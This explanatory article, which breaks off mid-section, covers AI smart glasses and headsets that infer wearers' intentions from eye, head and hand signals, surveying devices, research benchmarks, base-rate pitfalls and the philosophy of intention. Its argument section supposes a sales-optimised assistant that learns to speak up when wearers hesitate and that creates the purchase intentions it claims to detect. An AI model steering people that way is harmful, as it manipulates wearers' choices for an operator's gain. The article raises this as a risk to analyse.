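# Risks of AI assistants that infer intentions from gaze, head and hand movement

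## The devices, the signals and the argument for concern

AI glasses and mixed-reality headsets are computers that people wear on the face. A camera in the frame films roughly what the wearer sees, microphones pick up speech, and an AI assistant answers questions about the scene, usually aloud. Between 2010 and 2015, Google and the American company Vuzix tried to fit a smartphone's functions into glasses, but weak hardware and a shortage of apps kept most people away (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, a survey of the field). Smart glasses came back around 2023, when makers added multimodal models, which are AI models that take images or video, and often sound, together with text. A wearer can now look at a foreign street sign and ask what it means.

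Such an assistant can also infer things the wearer has not told it. Someone who glances at a kettle, turns towards it and reaches out is probably about to make a hot drink. The assistant could use that guess to offer a timer. The operator, the company that runs the assistant and decides what it should optimise for, could use the same guess to advertise a brand of tea just when the wearer is most likely to want some.

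### What each sensor measures

Egocentric sensing records the world and the wearer's body from the wearer's own position, using sensors on the head or wrist. Most of the data comes from the outward-facing camera. Most commercial glasses use an ultra-wide camera of 12 to 16 megapixels, which Yuan and colleagues consider sharp enough for recognising objects and recording activities. The camera films whatever is in front of the head, including the wearer's hands when they are in view, but it does not record which part of the picture the wearer is looking at.

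Inward-facing eye cameras supply that missing piece. They sit inside the frame, a few centimetres from the face, and film the pupils. Their resolution can be modest. The four in Samsung's Galaxy XR headset are 640 by 640 pixels each, according to Samsung's *Get the Galaxy XR and accessories*.

The motion sensor, or inertial measurement unit, measures acceleration and rotation. Devices use its readings to steady the camera's picture and to detect nods, head turns and walking. The readings are also a rough guide to attention. People tend to turn their heads towards things they want to examine, but their eyes can move far to either side while the head stays still. Some devices also have a depth sensor, which measures the distance to surrounding objects and so helps to locate them in three dimensions.

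Microphones record the wearer's voice and, unavoidably, other people's. The twelve products that Yuan and colleagues compare have three to six microphones each. A wrist sensor is the least common of these parts. Meta introduced one called the Neural Band with its Ray-Ban Display glasses, and it detects electrical signals from the muscles that move the hand (Meta, 2025).

### From an eye camera to a spoken reply

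A wearer in a supermarket aisle might look at a carton of oat milk and ask, "Is this one any good in coffee?" The assistant needs gaze data to identify what "this" refers to.

In the most common method, small infrared lamps light the eye while the camera films it. Software finds the centre of the pupil and the lamps' reflections on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. As the eye turns, the pupil shifts relative to the reflections, and the software calculates the direction of gaze from the size and direction of that shift. Eyes differ from person to person, so the wearer first looks at a few dots in known positions and the software corrects its estimates for that wearer.

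The device then projects the direction of gaze into the outward camera's image to get a gaze point, which is a pair of coordinates in that image. An error of one degree moves the gaze point by about 1.7 centimetres on a shelf one metre away, and by about 5 centimetres at three metres, which may be enough to land on the next carton.

Next, a multimodal model receives the picture with the gaze point marked on it, or a crop of the area around the point, and writes a description such as "14:02:07, wearer looks at oat milk, 0.8 seconds." The description omits the gaze point's margin of error, so a later program that reads it cannot account for the possibility that the wearer was looking at the almond milk instead.

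*Egocentric Co-Pilot* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working smart-glasses assistant that shows how such text becomes an answer. The system turns video and speech into a single chronological log. Each entry has a timestamp, a label for the kind of event (visual or spoken) and the content in words. A device with eye cameras could write its gaze descriptions into a log of the same form, although this system uses gaze elsewhere, in a layer that combines it with speech to produce commands.

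The system first judges what period a question concerns. For a question about the last few moments, it picks out the relevant log entries or clips and puts them in order. For a question that reaches further back, a smaller language model summarises older parts of the log, and the system adds the most relevant summaries. A multimodal model answers from this material, and a speech program reads the answer aloud. If the request is ambiguous, the system scores each possible reading and the option of asking the wearer what they meant, then takes the option with the highest score. To score the option of asking, it weighs the information it would gain against the bother of another question.

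Much of this work happens on a server. The system crops, shrinks and compresses the video before streaming it there. This is the usual arrangement because, as Yuan and colleagues explain, multimodal models still need more computing power than a processor in a spectacle frame can provide. Some products, such as Xiaomi's AI Glasses, also divide the work on the device. A chip that uses very little power monitors for a spoken wake word or a head movement, while the main processor stays in sleep mode until it is needed. This basic sensing can therefore run continuously without emptying the battery.

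The pictures and descriptions from which an operator could infer an intention therefore often pass through its own computers anyway. Text also takes little storage. One line of a hundred characters every ten seconds, over sixteen waking hours, takes up less than 0.6 megabytes, which is less than many single photographs. How much of this material an operator stores depends on the product's privacy features and the company's policies.

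### Reading eye movements and test scores

When people look at a still scene, their eyes rest on one spot, typically for a few tenths of a second, and then jump to another. The rest is called a fixation and the jump is called a saccade. A saccade usually lasts less than a tenth of a second, and people take in very little visual detail during it. For most purposes, then, the useful output of an eye tracker is a list of fixations, each with a location and a duration.

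Eye cameras also record pupil size. The pupil responds mainly to light, narrowing when it is bright and widening when it is dim, but it also widens slightly with mental effort and excitement. Inferring effort from pupil size requires separating this small change from the larger changes that light can cause, such as when a cloud passes.

Knowing the chance level, the score that random guessing would get, helps in judging any claim that a system can "predict" what a wearer will do. A system that is right 60% of the time about which cup a person will pick up has done well if there were four cups, where chance level is 25%, but rather poorly if there were two, where it is 50%.

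The base rate, which is how often the thing to be detected occurs, matters a great deal outside the laboratory. Suppose a wearer wants help in 1 moment out of 100, and a detector catches 90% of those moments but also fires in 10% of the others. Over 1,000 moments, it will catch 9 of the 10 real ones and raise 99 false alarms, so only 9 of its 108 alerts, about 8%, will be right. If an experimenter had tested the same detector on moments in which people wanted help half the time, 90% of its alerts would have been right. A low base rate can also make plain accuracy misleadingly high, because a program that never detects anything would be right about 99% of the first set of moments.

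### Which products track the eyes

As of December 2026, eye tracking is mainly a feature of headsets. Samsung says its Galaxy XR has four eye-tracking cameras, six outward cameras that follow the hands, six microphones and Google's Gemini assistant. Apple's specifications for the Vision Pro with the M5 chip also list four eye-tracking cameras, along with two main cameras and six that track the surroundings. The makers include eye cameras because a headset has no mouse, and anything else that gaze reveals is a by-product of using it as a control. In *Change the reality of work*, Samsung presents eye tracking as a way to move through menus with a glance.

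Most smart glasses that people wear in the street do not track the wearer's eyes. Meta sells the second generation of its Ray-Ban Meta glasses from $379 as a hands-free camera and AI assistant. They record outward video but have no eye tracking. The Ray-Ban Display adds a wristband and a small screen in one lens, but it has no eye cameras either. Yuan and colleagues compare twelve products, including glasses from Xiaomi, Huawei and other Chinese makers, on cameras, motion stabilisation, spatial awareness, microphones and displays. Their comparison has no column for eye tracking, which suggests that everyday glasses do not yet compete on it.

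Google has joined this market with glasses that Samsung engineered and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster designed. They include Gemini and a 12-megapixel camera, and pre-orders opened on 12 November 2026 (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*). Wearers operate them mainly by voice, according to Dezeen's *Google and Samsung's Intelligent Eyewear frames by Gentle Monster*.

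Snap, the company behind Snapchat, makes SPECS, glasses that overlay digital objects on the wearer's view. They cost $2,195, and Snap planned to ship them in autumn 2026, according to Popa's *Snap launches its AR glasses at $2,195 as a consumer product* (2026). Snap's *Introducing SPECS Augmented Reality Glasses* (2026) describes fast hand tracking and a processor used only for computer vision. iThinkDifferent's *SPECS augmented reality glasses bring Snap into full AR computing* reports that the glasses also have infrared tracking cameras. Infrared cameras can follow hands or eyes, so their presence does not show whether SPECS track gaze.

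Meta supplies researchers with its Aria glasses, which contain eye cameras. Experiments with them show what glasses could reveal about a wearer, but they are a poor guide to the Ray-Bans sold in shops, which reveal less.

The gap may narrow. Fortune (2025) reported in June 2025 that Meta intended to release its Orion glasses, which have eye tracking, in 2027. Such plans slip, and privacy concerns may also hold companies back. Apple has reportedly put off its own smart glasses until 2027 (Hall, 2026, *Apple delays smart glasses over privacy fears, launch expected in 2027*). Headsets are also getting lighter. Meta has announced a $1,300 virtual-reality device for 2027 that weighs about 100 grams, and reduced the weight by moving the processor and battery into a separate unit that fits in a pocket (Horaczek, 2026, *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses*).

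Sales figures suggest that the market is large for devices with outward cameras and probably small for those with eye cameras. The research firm Omdia counted 4.2 million AI glasses shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, 127% more than a year earlier, with 3.4 million of them from Meta (EconoTimes, *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds*, 2026). The Next Web's *Google partners with Warby Parker and Gentle Monster for Gemini-powered smart glasses* puts Meta's 2025 sales at roughly seven million pairs.

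These numbers are hard to reconcile. Omdia's growth rate implies that all makers together shipped about 1.9 million pairs in the first half of 2025, so Meta would have had to sell more than five million in the second half. Christmas and a new model in September might explain that, or the two counts may cover different things. Either way, the total is several million.

Growth may have slowed since then. EssilorLuxottica, which makes the Ray-Ban glasses with Meta, reported a 20% rise in wearables revenue for the third quarter of 2026 (*Chiffre d'affaires T3*, 2026), though that category also includes its Nuance Audio products. Headsets have done worse. Fortune wrote in 2025 that the $3,500 Vision Pro had failed to catch on.

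### The argument in four premises

The case for concern about these devices runs as follows.

1. AI glasses and headsets capture signals from the wearer's surroundings, eyes, head and hands.
2. These signals reveal the wearer's intentions: what the wearer is about to do, is trying to achieve or would ask for.
3. Knowing a person's intentions gives power over that person's choices.
4. Existing safeguards, technical and legal, do not prevent operators from misusing that power.

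If all four hold, an operator can steer wearers in ways they would reject if they understood them, and nothing reliably prevents this. This can happen even if the operator means no harm. For example, a company might train an assistant to increase sales and let it observe where people look before they buy. The assistant could then learn to speak up when wearers hesitate, without anyone at the company planning it.

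Part of this worry is old, because search engines and phones have been guessing what people want for twenty years. But people choose what to type into a search engine, whereas they make most of their saccades without deciding to, and they often look at an object before they reach for it. Glasses also gather evidence in kitchens and shops, when the wearer isn't asking for anything.

The first premise holds in full for only some current devices, such as the Galaxy XR and the Vision Pro. For the millions of people whose devices have only outward-facing cameras, it holds for the scene, the head and any hands in view, but an operator would have to estimate gaze from the direction of the head.

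The third premise needs more support than it may seem to, because knowing that someone is about to pick up a cup is not enough to change which cup they pick up. The operator would also need a way to intervene in the second or two before the hand arrives, and the wearer would have to respond to the intervention.

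## What it means to infer an intention

The word "intention" in the second premise covers several things, some much easier to infer than others. Suppose a man wearing AI glasses reaches for a bag of flour. His movement intention is to grasp the bag, and his goal is to bake a loaf. His request, meaning what he would ask the assistant at this moment, might be how many grams of flour are in a cup. He may also have a long-term plan to spend less on food, partly by baking at home.

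### From the next movement to next year

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe connected such levels with the question "Why?" In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water. He is pumping to refill a house's supply, and he is refilling it because the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people inside. A camera pointed at his hands would record the same movement if he knew nothing about the poison.

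So a description of what someone is doing may leave out the intention. *EgoOmniWorld* (2026), a project that generates questions about first-person video, does not automatically count a paraphrase of the wearer's current action as a description of an intention. Where the video and sound give no evidence of an intention, the project leaves the entry blank rather than filling it in from common sense.

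Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *EgoIntent*, tested how well people can infer intentions at some of these levels. They cut videos of cooking, repairs and other everyday tasks into steps of at most ten seconds and hid the end of each step. Three people watched 320 of the clips. They judged that a viewer could identify the immediate aim in 91.6% of them, the step's role in the larger task in 84.9%, and the next action in 70.8%. They saw several reasonable next actions in 32.8% of the clips and thought nobody could reliably predict the next action in another 29.1%, leaving about 38% with one clear answer.

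What the person in the video will do in the next few seconds is harder to infer than the purpose of the whole task, probably in part because he has not decided yet. Michael Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* describes people as planning creatures who often settle in advance what they will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), in its account of his later work, explains that these plans are usually partial and that people fill in the details as they go. The baker has decided to make bread, but perhaps not whether to fetch the yeast or the scales first. If he hasn't, there is no fact about his next action for an assistant to discover. Once he has started to reach, there is something to infer, because his hand is already moving toward a particular object.

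Inferring a request is odder, because the wearer may not have one in mind. The assistant has to infer what he would ask for, which depends on what he already knows and what he thinks the assistant can do. An assistant could correctly infer that the man is baking and still be wrong to read out a recipe he knows by heart.

A long-term intention can be definite and still leave nothing for a sensor to record. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone can intend to write a book review without having opened the book. An assistant would have to learn of such a plan from speech, a calendar or months of logged behaviour.

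### Looking, liking and feeling

Attention, preference and emotion are easy to mistake for intention. Attention is what a person is taking in at the moment, preference is liking one option more than another, and emotion is a feeling such as excitement or disgust. A person can have all three towards an object without planning to do anything about it. In Bratman's view, these states lack the commitment that intention involves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his case, an intention controls what people do, and they tend not to reconsider it once they have formed it, whereas even their strongest desire may not have these effects.

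A shopper might stare at a chocolate cake she has resolved not to buy. She would enjoy it more than anything else on the shelf, and her pupils may widen, but she intends to go home without it. Another shopper, who came in to buy that cake and is checking that it will feed eight, might produce much the same recording. *In the Eye of MLLM* (Peng, Hua and colleagues, 2025) calls gaze an "indicator of user intent", and it may well be one on average. But the first shopper's gaze indicates a desire she is resisting, and resisting involves no movement that a camera could detect.

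The shopper may still give in and buy the cake. People sometimes act against their own judgement, as when a smoker decides he ought to quit but keeps smoking. A program that forecast a sale would then be right about what she did but wrong about what she intended at the time of the forecast. An operator that wants to sell cake has little reason to care about this difference, but it matters to the shopper because a well-timed remark about the cake could weaken her resolve.

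Someone who reaches for a phone out of habit makes a clear movement but may have no goal. Anscombe's question "Why?" helps show whether he acted intentionally. If he answers "I did not know I was doing that", the question does not apply, and he did not reach for the phone intentionally. If he answers "for no particular reason", the question applies, and he acted intentionally but with no further aim.

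Such reaches seem to be common. Heitmayer's *Why Are Smartphones Disruptive?* draws on 200 hours of video from cameras worn by 37 people, and traces the 1,130 phone uses in it to routines and habits. The participants, who were in their twenties, started 89% of these uses without being prompted by an alert (LSE's *We engage with our phones every five minutes, new study shows*, 2020). Heitmayer recalls in LSE's *Screen time* that many were surprised, when they watched the footage with him, at how often they checked their phones.

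Habit doesn't rule out intention, though. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) studied people's everyday behaviour. Vincent says in AlphaGalileo's *Our actions are dictated by "autopilot", not choice, finds new study* that habit prompts two-thirds of what people do and that most of these habits fit their intentions. An assistant might therefore predict the reach for the phone very well. But if it must also supply a goal, it could wrongly log "wants to message a friend" for a man who wanted nothing in particular.

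### Three stand-ins for the correct answer

To score a guess, a researcher needs a correct answer to compare it with, and nobody can observe an intention directly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HumanCOIN*, collected 12,500 hours of people handling objects. They estimated or measured gaze throughout, and added muscle sensors for some of the recordings and scalp electrodes for 500 hours. Even so, they treat intention as a hidden quantity, *z*, in this equation:

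p(a | o) = ∫ p(a | o, z) p(z | o) dz

Here *o* is what the camera observes and *a* is the action. The equation sums the probability of the action under each intention the person might have, weighted by how likely that intention is in the scene. Suppose half the people who walk up to a fridge want milk, half want juice, and both groups always open the door. Seeing someone open the door then leaves the odds between milk and juice at fifty-fifty. Gaze, muscle and brain signals can shift such odds, but Wu and colleagues do not claim that these signals identify the intention, *z*.

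Researchers therefore use a stand-in for the intention. They can tell participants which goal to act out and treat that goal as the correct answer, as Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*. The label is then certain, but the participant's real goal is to follow the script. A man who has forgotten his keys walks out of the door without showing any sign of it, whereas someone acting the part may glance at the key hook to make the scene clear. Script-writers also have reason to choose scenes where the goal is visible. A system that does well on such clips may do worse on ordinary behaviour, which is often aimless or hard to read.

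Another approach is to ask the wearer. In *EgoIntrospect* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants spoke their requests aloud as they arose and reviewed the recordings within the following week. A self-report can reveal an intention that the wearer never carried out, as when a shopper resolves not to buy a cake but then buys it. It is mostly right to trust what people say about their own intentions, but they remember striking moments better than ordinary ones and can sincerely explain choices they never made.

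The evidence for this comes from experiments on "choice blindness". In the first, participants picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained why. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. Researchers have also tried a similar swap on supermarket shoppers, by turning over double-ended jam jars between tastes (*Magic on the Menu*).

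I would not stretch these results too far.

The participants were making quick choices between strangers' faces, which is very different from misremembering why they went into a shop. Some may also have noticed more than they reported. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people can detect a swap covertly. Still, the results are evidence against treating a later explanation as a record of the earlier intention.

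The remaining stand-in for intention is what the wearer did next. Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025), for instance, derived the correct goals in *EgoToM* from later events in each video. Later behaviour is easy to collect and does not require the wearer to play a part or recall anything. However, as Wu and colleagues point out, it differs from the intention whenever an attempt fails or the person gives up. A woman who walks to the shelf for rice but takes a phone call and leaves without it would be recorded as never having wanted rice.

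Anscombe illustrates this error with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper has made a mistake and should change what is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective should correct the list. A model that learns only from later behaviour is in the detective's position. If it predicts that the shopper will pick up the wrong tin of tomatoes and he does, its prediction counts as correct, even though he meant to buy another.

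### A detector that is right 90% of the time

The base rate of an intention, meaning how often it occurs, affects how reliable a detection is, even when the measure standing in for the intention is perfect. In a hypothetical case, a wearer intends to buy something in 2% of moments, and a detector is right 90% of the time, whether or not the intention is present. About 16% of the moments it flags would involve an intention to buy.

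| Out of 10,000 moments | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to buy | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Does not intend to buy | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 alarms are correct, or about 15%. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to be right 98% of the time, both when an intention is present and when it is absent. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, since an intention is present in only 20 of the 8,840 moments without one.

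Whether 15% is a poor result depends on who uses the predictions. An assistant that is wrong about five times in six would annoy its wearer. But an advertiser could use its alarms to find moments when an intention to buy is nearly eight times as common as usual, and a wasted advertisement may cost very little. An operator can therefore profit from guesses that are mostly wrong, so the low figure is less reassuring than it looks.

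In practice the 2% would be uncertain too, because any estimate of how often people intend to buy must also rely on a script, a self-report or later behaviour.

### When the suggestion comes first

An assistant can also make its guesses come true. Suppose it responds to each of the 1,160 alarms by offering to order the product. All 180 wearers who already intended to buy accept, and so do 10% of the other 980, who had no such intention before the offer. If the operator counts all 278 purchases as correct detections, the detector's measured success rate rises from about 15% to 24%, although the detector has not improved. Training the next version on those purchases would teach it to find people who respond to suggestions.

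The 98 extra buyers did form real intentions. On Bratman's account, they intended to buy because they had settled on buying, and people often settle on things at a friend's suggestion. The claim to have *detected* their intentions is false, since these did not exist when the alarm went off. Asking the buyers might not clear this up. Anscombe discusses the answer "I put it down because he told me to" as a case in which the line between a cause and a reason is not sharp.

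The philosopher David Velleman holds that intentions are a kind of self-fulfilling expectation, which people are motivated to confirm because they want to understand their own actions. If so, an assistant that announces "you're about to make tea" might create the expectation, and so the intention. Bratman objects that, on this theory, believing you will trip over a step should motivate you to trip. His objection seems right, and it suggests that the announcement would work only if the person already had some desire to do what it describes, as the shopper would with the cake.

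Choice-blindness experiments offer some evidence that giving people a false account of their choice can change what they want. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people come to like the rejected option more within seconds of seeing it presented as their choice. Other experiments have reported shifts in voting intentions. An assistant that only offers a product intervenes less strongly, because it does not tell wearers that they have already chosen it.

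The same problem can enter a dataset before any product exists. For one part of *EgoIntrospect*, a program generated suggestions every five minutes of recording, and participants later selected those they would have accepted. Their selections show which offers people welcome on reflection, but not whether anyone wanted the help before reading the offer.

An operator could measure how many purchases its assistant causes by keeping it silent after a random share of alarms. In the invented example, about 15% of the wearers who heard nothing would buy, against 24% of those who received an offer, so the offer accounts for roughly 8 percentage points. Some of that difference might come from people who had meant to buy the product but forgot until the assistant reminded them. A shopping list written before the trip would help to distinguish these reminders from new intentions.

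## What eyes, head and hands reveal about the next action

A wearer's next hand movement is the intention most likely to show in sensor data, because people usually look at an object before they touch it. In a 1999 study of people making tea, Michael Land, Neil Mennie and Jennifer Rusted found that the eyes typically landed on an object 0.56 seconds before the hand began to use it. The eyes moved on to the next object about 0.61 seconds before the hands had finished with the last one. *How Much Future Helps?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that gaze leads the hands by roughly half a second to a second.

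The eyes move first because only a small area at the centre of the retina picks up fine detail. Someone who wants to lift a mug has to look straight at it to see exactly where the handle is (Wilson, Sendhilnathan and colleagues, 2025, *Eye Gaze as a Signal for Conveying User Attention in Contextual AI*). In experiments that Roland Johansson and colleagues published in 2001, people picked up a bar and steered it round an obstacle to press a switch. They looked at the spot where they would grip the bar, at the obstacle and at the switch, but not at their own hand or at the bar as it moved. Where someone looks during a task therefore tends to show where their hand is going next.

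Mary Hayhoe and colleagues reported in 2003 that people making sandwiches sometimes looked at an item even earlier, a few seconds before reaching for it. These early glances are harder to use for prediction because people also look at many things they never pick up.

The head turns too, usually just after the eyes. *Seeing My Future* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier experiments that found this order. Head direction is therefore a later cue than gaze, and it is also less precise.

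*GazeAgent* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured eye, head and hand movements together in recordings of everyday life from Meta's Aria research glasses. Software picked out candidate moments, and five people marked those in which the wearer had to look precisely at something, such as the edge of a strip of tape. In the moments all five accepted, the median angle between gaze and hand was 3.2 degrees, compared with 13.2 degrees in those all five rejected. The head turned at about 28 degrees per second before the action, 13 during it and 30 afterwards. Some of that slowing comes from the method, because the software chose candidates partly because the head was steady.

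A lead of half a second gives an operator little time to influence the wearer. A spoken sentence takes longer, so an assistant that detected a reach only from the fixation before it could seldom talk the wearer out of it, but a display could highlight another product in time. The operator has more time if the wearer must first cross a room or is comparing packets at a shelf.

### Predicting when someone will choose

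David-John, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Gaze-Based Prediction of the Intent to Interact in Virtual Reality*, tested whether eye movements show that a person is about to select something. Fifteen people selected items in virtual reality while a headset tracked their eyes. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that estimates probabilities, predicted when a selection would begin. The most useful measurements included the speed of the gaze, the pattern of saccades (quick jumps of the eyes), and whether the eyes were scanning the scene or examining one part of it.

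The predictions in *GazeIntent* (Narkar, Michalak and colleagues, 2024) were not accurate enough to run a product. They scored 0.12 on a measure that averages precision, the share of alarms that are right, across alarm thresholds. A perfect system would score 1, and random guessing would score about the base rate, which is the share of moments in which people were selecting something. If that share were only a few per cent, 0.12 would be comfortably better than guessing, but most alarms would still be false.

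Narkar and colleagues did much better with a neural network. Eighteen people in a headset saw three numbers at a time and had to choose the one that divided evenly by, say, nine, by pointing a controller and pulling its trigger. The network examined about a quarter of a second of eye movement and judged whether a trigger pull would follow within a second. It reached an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines precision, P, with recall, R, which is the share of real events that the system catches:

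F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Participants pulled the trigger after about one in ten stretches of data. A program that always predicted a pull would have a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.18. The network scored far higher, but it had been trained on earlier trials by the same people, and the task had a steady rhythm. After every choice, participants pointed the controller at the floor to bring up the next row.

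People select things less often in ordinary life than in the experiment. If the network's precision and recall were both 0.94 in the experiment, it would raise a false alarm in about 0.7% of the moments without a selection. At the same error rates, only about 59% of its alarms would be right if people selected something in 1 moment out of 100 instead of 1 in 10.

A second experiment used the network's predictions in real time. Sixteen people selected objects by looking at them for a required time, which the system shortened whenever it predicted a selection. In a sliding-number puzzle, the eight people who had also taken part in the first experiment made an average of 192 selections with the general version of the system, against 69 with a fixed delay. Yet seven of the eight preferred the fixed delay for the puzzle. The counts include both wanted and unwanted selections, and a system that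 acts sooner on a glance may produce more of both.

### Predicting which object comes next

The network in *GazeIntent* used eye movements but had no information about what the person was looking at, so it could predict that a choice was coming but not what the person would choose. Much of the work on predicting the chosen object comes from robotics, because a robot that helps someone grasp things has to identify which one they want.

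The review *Gaze-based intention estimation* (Belardinelli, 2023) describes eye movements as an early and reliable cue to each step of a task. *Natural grasp intention recognition based on gaze fixation in human-robot interaction* (2020) reports that a few fixations are enough to recognise that someone intends to grasp an object. *Estimating manipulation intentions to ease teleoperation* (Robohub, 2022) describes a model that Belardinelli and colleagues built in 2022, which combined gaze with movement while people picked up and placed virtual objects. The model was meant to help a person steer a distant robot arm.

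Guessing a person's intention early can save time. *Design and Implementation of a Human-Robot Joint Action Framework using Augmented Reality* (2022) describes two results by Huang and colleagues. A program using gaze alone predicted what people would ask for with 76% accuracy, and a robot using such predictions reached the right object 2.5 seconds sooner than one that waited to react. In 2019 Newn, Tag and colleagues, in *AI-mediated gaze-based intention recognition for smart eyewear*, proposed glasses with an artificial agent that would "discreetly identify the user's intentions through gaze" and offer help.

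Xu and colleagues tested a more recent system on people doing household tasks in Aria glasses. It used one second of gaze, head and hand movement to predict which objects the person would handle during the next second. The system first rated 48 objects by how likely the person was to handle them, then made detailed predictions about the top 12. Its average precision was 98.6 out of 100.

Much of that score probably comes from actions already under way, since someone who is holding a cup will usually still be holding it a second later. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, using only clips in which the person started or stopped handling something between the first second and the next. The score fell to 70.5, and the score of an earlier system, PickAndPlace, fell from 68.7 to 35.6. The harder test better indicates what an assistant could anticipate, because an operator gains little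 from predicting that a wearer will keep holding a cup.

The new system also received the exact position and name of every object from a digital copy of the apartment. In an ordinary kitchen, software in a pair of glasses would have to work these out from the camera's picture and would sometimes get them wrong. Xu and colleagues also tried the system in a live virtual room, where it again beat PickAndPlace. But there too the software was given every object's position, and the trial consisted of six sequences of about a minute each.

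The same system was much worse at predicting where people would look. Its forecasts of gaze over the next second were off by 14 degrees on average, or about 25 centimetres on a surface one metre away. People make several fixations a second, and many of them have little to do with the object they're about to pick up.

Wilson and colleagues at Meta tried a general-purpose multimodal model instead. They gave their company's Llama 3.2, released in 2024, a picture from the wearer's point of view, a list of the visible objects and the names of up to ten objects the wearer had recently looked at. Without special training, the model named the object the wearer would touch within the next second in up to 49.5% of 237 cases. Guessing at random from the visible objects did worst of the methods they compared. Simple rules, such as choosing the object the wearer had looked at most, also did fairly well,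 so the gaze record itself contained much of the useful information.

In all 237 cases the wearer touched something within the second, and the model had to pick an object because it could not answer "nothing". An assistant in daily use would also have to predict whether a touch was coming. If 59% of its alarms were right about the timing, as in the earlier calculation, and it then named the right object half the time, fewer than 30% of its alarms would be right about both. A newer model, or one trained for the purpose, would probably do better than Llama 3.2.

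All these predictions rely on the gaze point landing on the right object. When Zhang and colleagues tested Aria glasses on ten people, the median error was 3.5 degrees after standard calibration. It rose to 5.1 degrees after the wearers adjusted the frame, jumped and jogged, and took the glasses off and put them back on. Recalibrating the glasses during ordinary tasks, by inferring what the wearer was looking at, cut the error after these disturbances to 2.8 degrees.

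Wilson and colleagues found that the household objects people looked at had a typical radius of about 4 degrees in the wearer's view, while the objects they were handling had a radius of nearly 11. A five-degree error will usually leave the gaze point on a saucepan in the wearer's hands, but may move it off a jar that the wearer is only considering. Eye tracking is therefore more dependable once a movement is in progress than while the wearer is still comparing objects, which is the period that would interest an advertiser more.

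### Anticipating actions from video alone

Glasses with only an outward-facing camera can still record hands, tools and the state of a room. A running tap and a dirty plate suggest what will happen next, even without eye tracking.

The best-known test uses EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a collection of unscripted cooking videos from head-mounted cameras. Software must predict the verb and object of an action, such as "open fridge", from video that ends one second before the action begins. In 2025 Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict missing parts of videos, had the right answer among its five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over kinds of action. Five random guesses would almost never include the right answer, because there are thousands of combinations of verb and object.

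Accuracy falls as the software predicts further ahead. Antonino Furnari and Giovanni Maria Farinella measured this in 2019 on an earlier edition of the kitchen videos. Their system's five guesses included the right action about 39% of the time at a quarter of a second ahead, 35% at one second and 29% at two seconds. They counted every clip equally instead of averaging over kinds of action, so these percentages are not comparable with V-JEPA 2's.

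The decline is more gradual than the eyes' half-second lead might suggest, probably because tasks have an order. Someone who has just cracked an egg into a bowl will probably want a fork or whisk next, whatever their hands are doing at that moment. Task order remains useful for prediction longer than a glance does, but it is less specific, since it can indicate that the person will want a whisk but not which one.

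No system should be expected to reach 100% on such tests, since many moments have no single clear next action, as viewers in Pan and colleagues' study judged. Allowing five guesses accounts for some of this uncertainty, but it also gives higher scores than an assistant would get if it had to act on a single guess.

### Muscle signals at the wrist

A wristband measures signals more closely tied to the movement itself. When someone decides to pinch finger and thumb together, nerves carry the command to muscles in the forearm, and the muscle fibres produce small voltages as they contract. Electrodes in the band detect these voltages through the skin. Pressing a fingertip lightly against the thumb takes muscle activity even if the finger barely moves, so the band can register a gesture that a camera would miss, including one made with a hand in a pocket.

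*A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, published in *Nature* in 2025, describes Meta's wristband. Meta trained the software on recordings from thousands of people so that it would work for new users without individual training. People wrote with finger movements at a median of 20.9 words per minute, and in a separate test the system recognised 0.88 gestures per second. These results show that the band can decode deliberate commands from small movements, but not that it can predict an action before someone starts it.

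The wristband can detect a movement only shortly before it becomes visible. Muscles become electrically active a few tens of milliseconds before the limb moves, roughly a tenth of the time by which the eyes lead the hand. A signal from the forearm may show that the fingers are closing, but not what they are closing on. An assistant would need gaze or video to identify the object, and could use the wristband to confirm that a movement had begun.

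Facebook's *Systems and methods for signaling the onset of a user's intent*, a patent document from before the company renamed itself Meta, covers using neuromuscular signals to anticipate that a person intends to interact with something, including physical objects. The document is better evidence of the company's interest than of its ability, because a patent can cover a method that nobody has shown to work well.

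### Estimating gaze without an eye tracker

Everyday smart glasses from Meta and its competitors mostly lack eye cameras, but software can estimate gaze from the outward-facing camera's images. Researchers train a model on recordings from people who wore both a head camera and an eye tracker. The model learns where people tend to look in each kind of scene, such as at the tip of the knife when chopping. For each new image, it produces a heat map with the highest values where the wearer is probably looking.

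In *ARGaze*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave their model a short memory because gaze often stays in one place or returns to it. Along with the current picture, the model uses its own last three heat maps and a close-up of the area it last selected. The researchers scored it by the overlap between the predicted and true areas, again using F1. They also scored two methods that ignore the picture. One always guesses the centre, and the other the places where people in the dataset looked most often.

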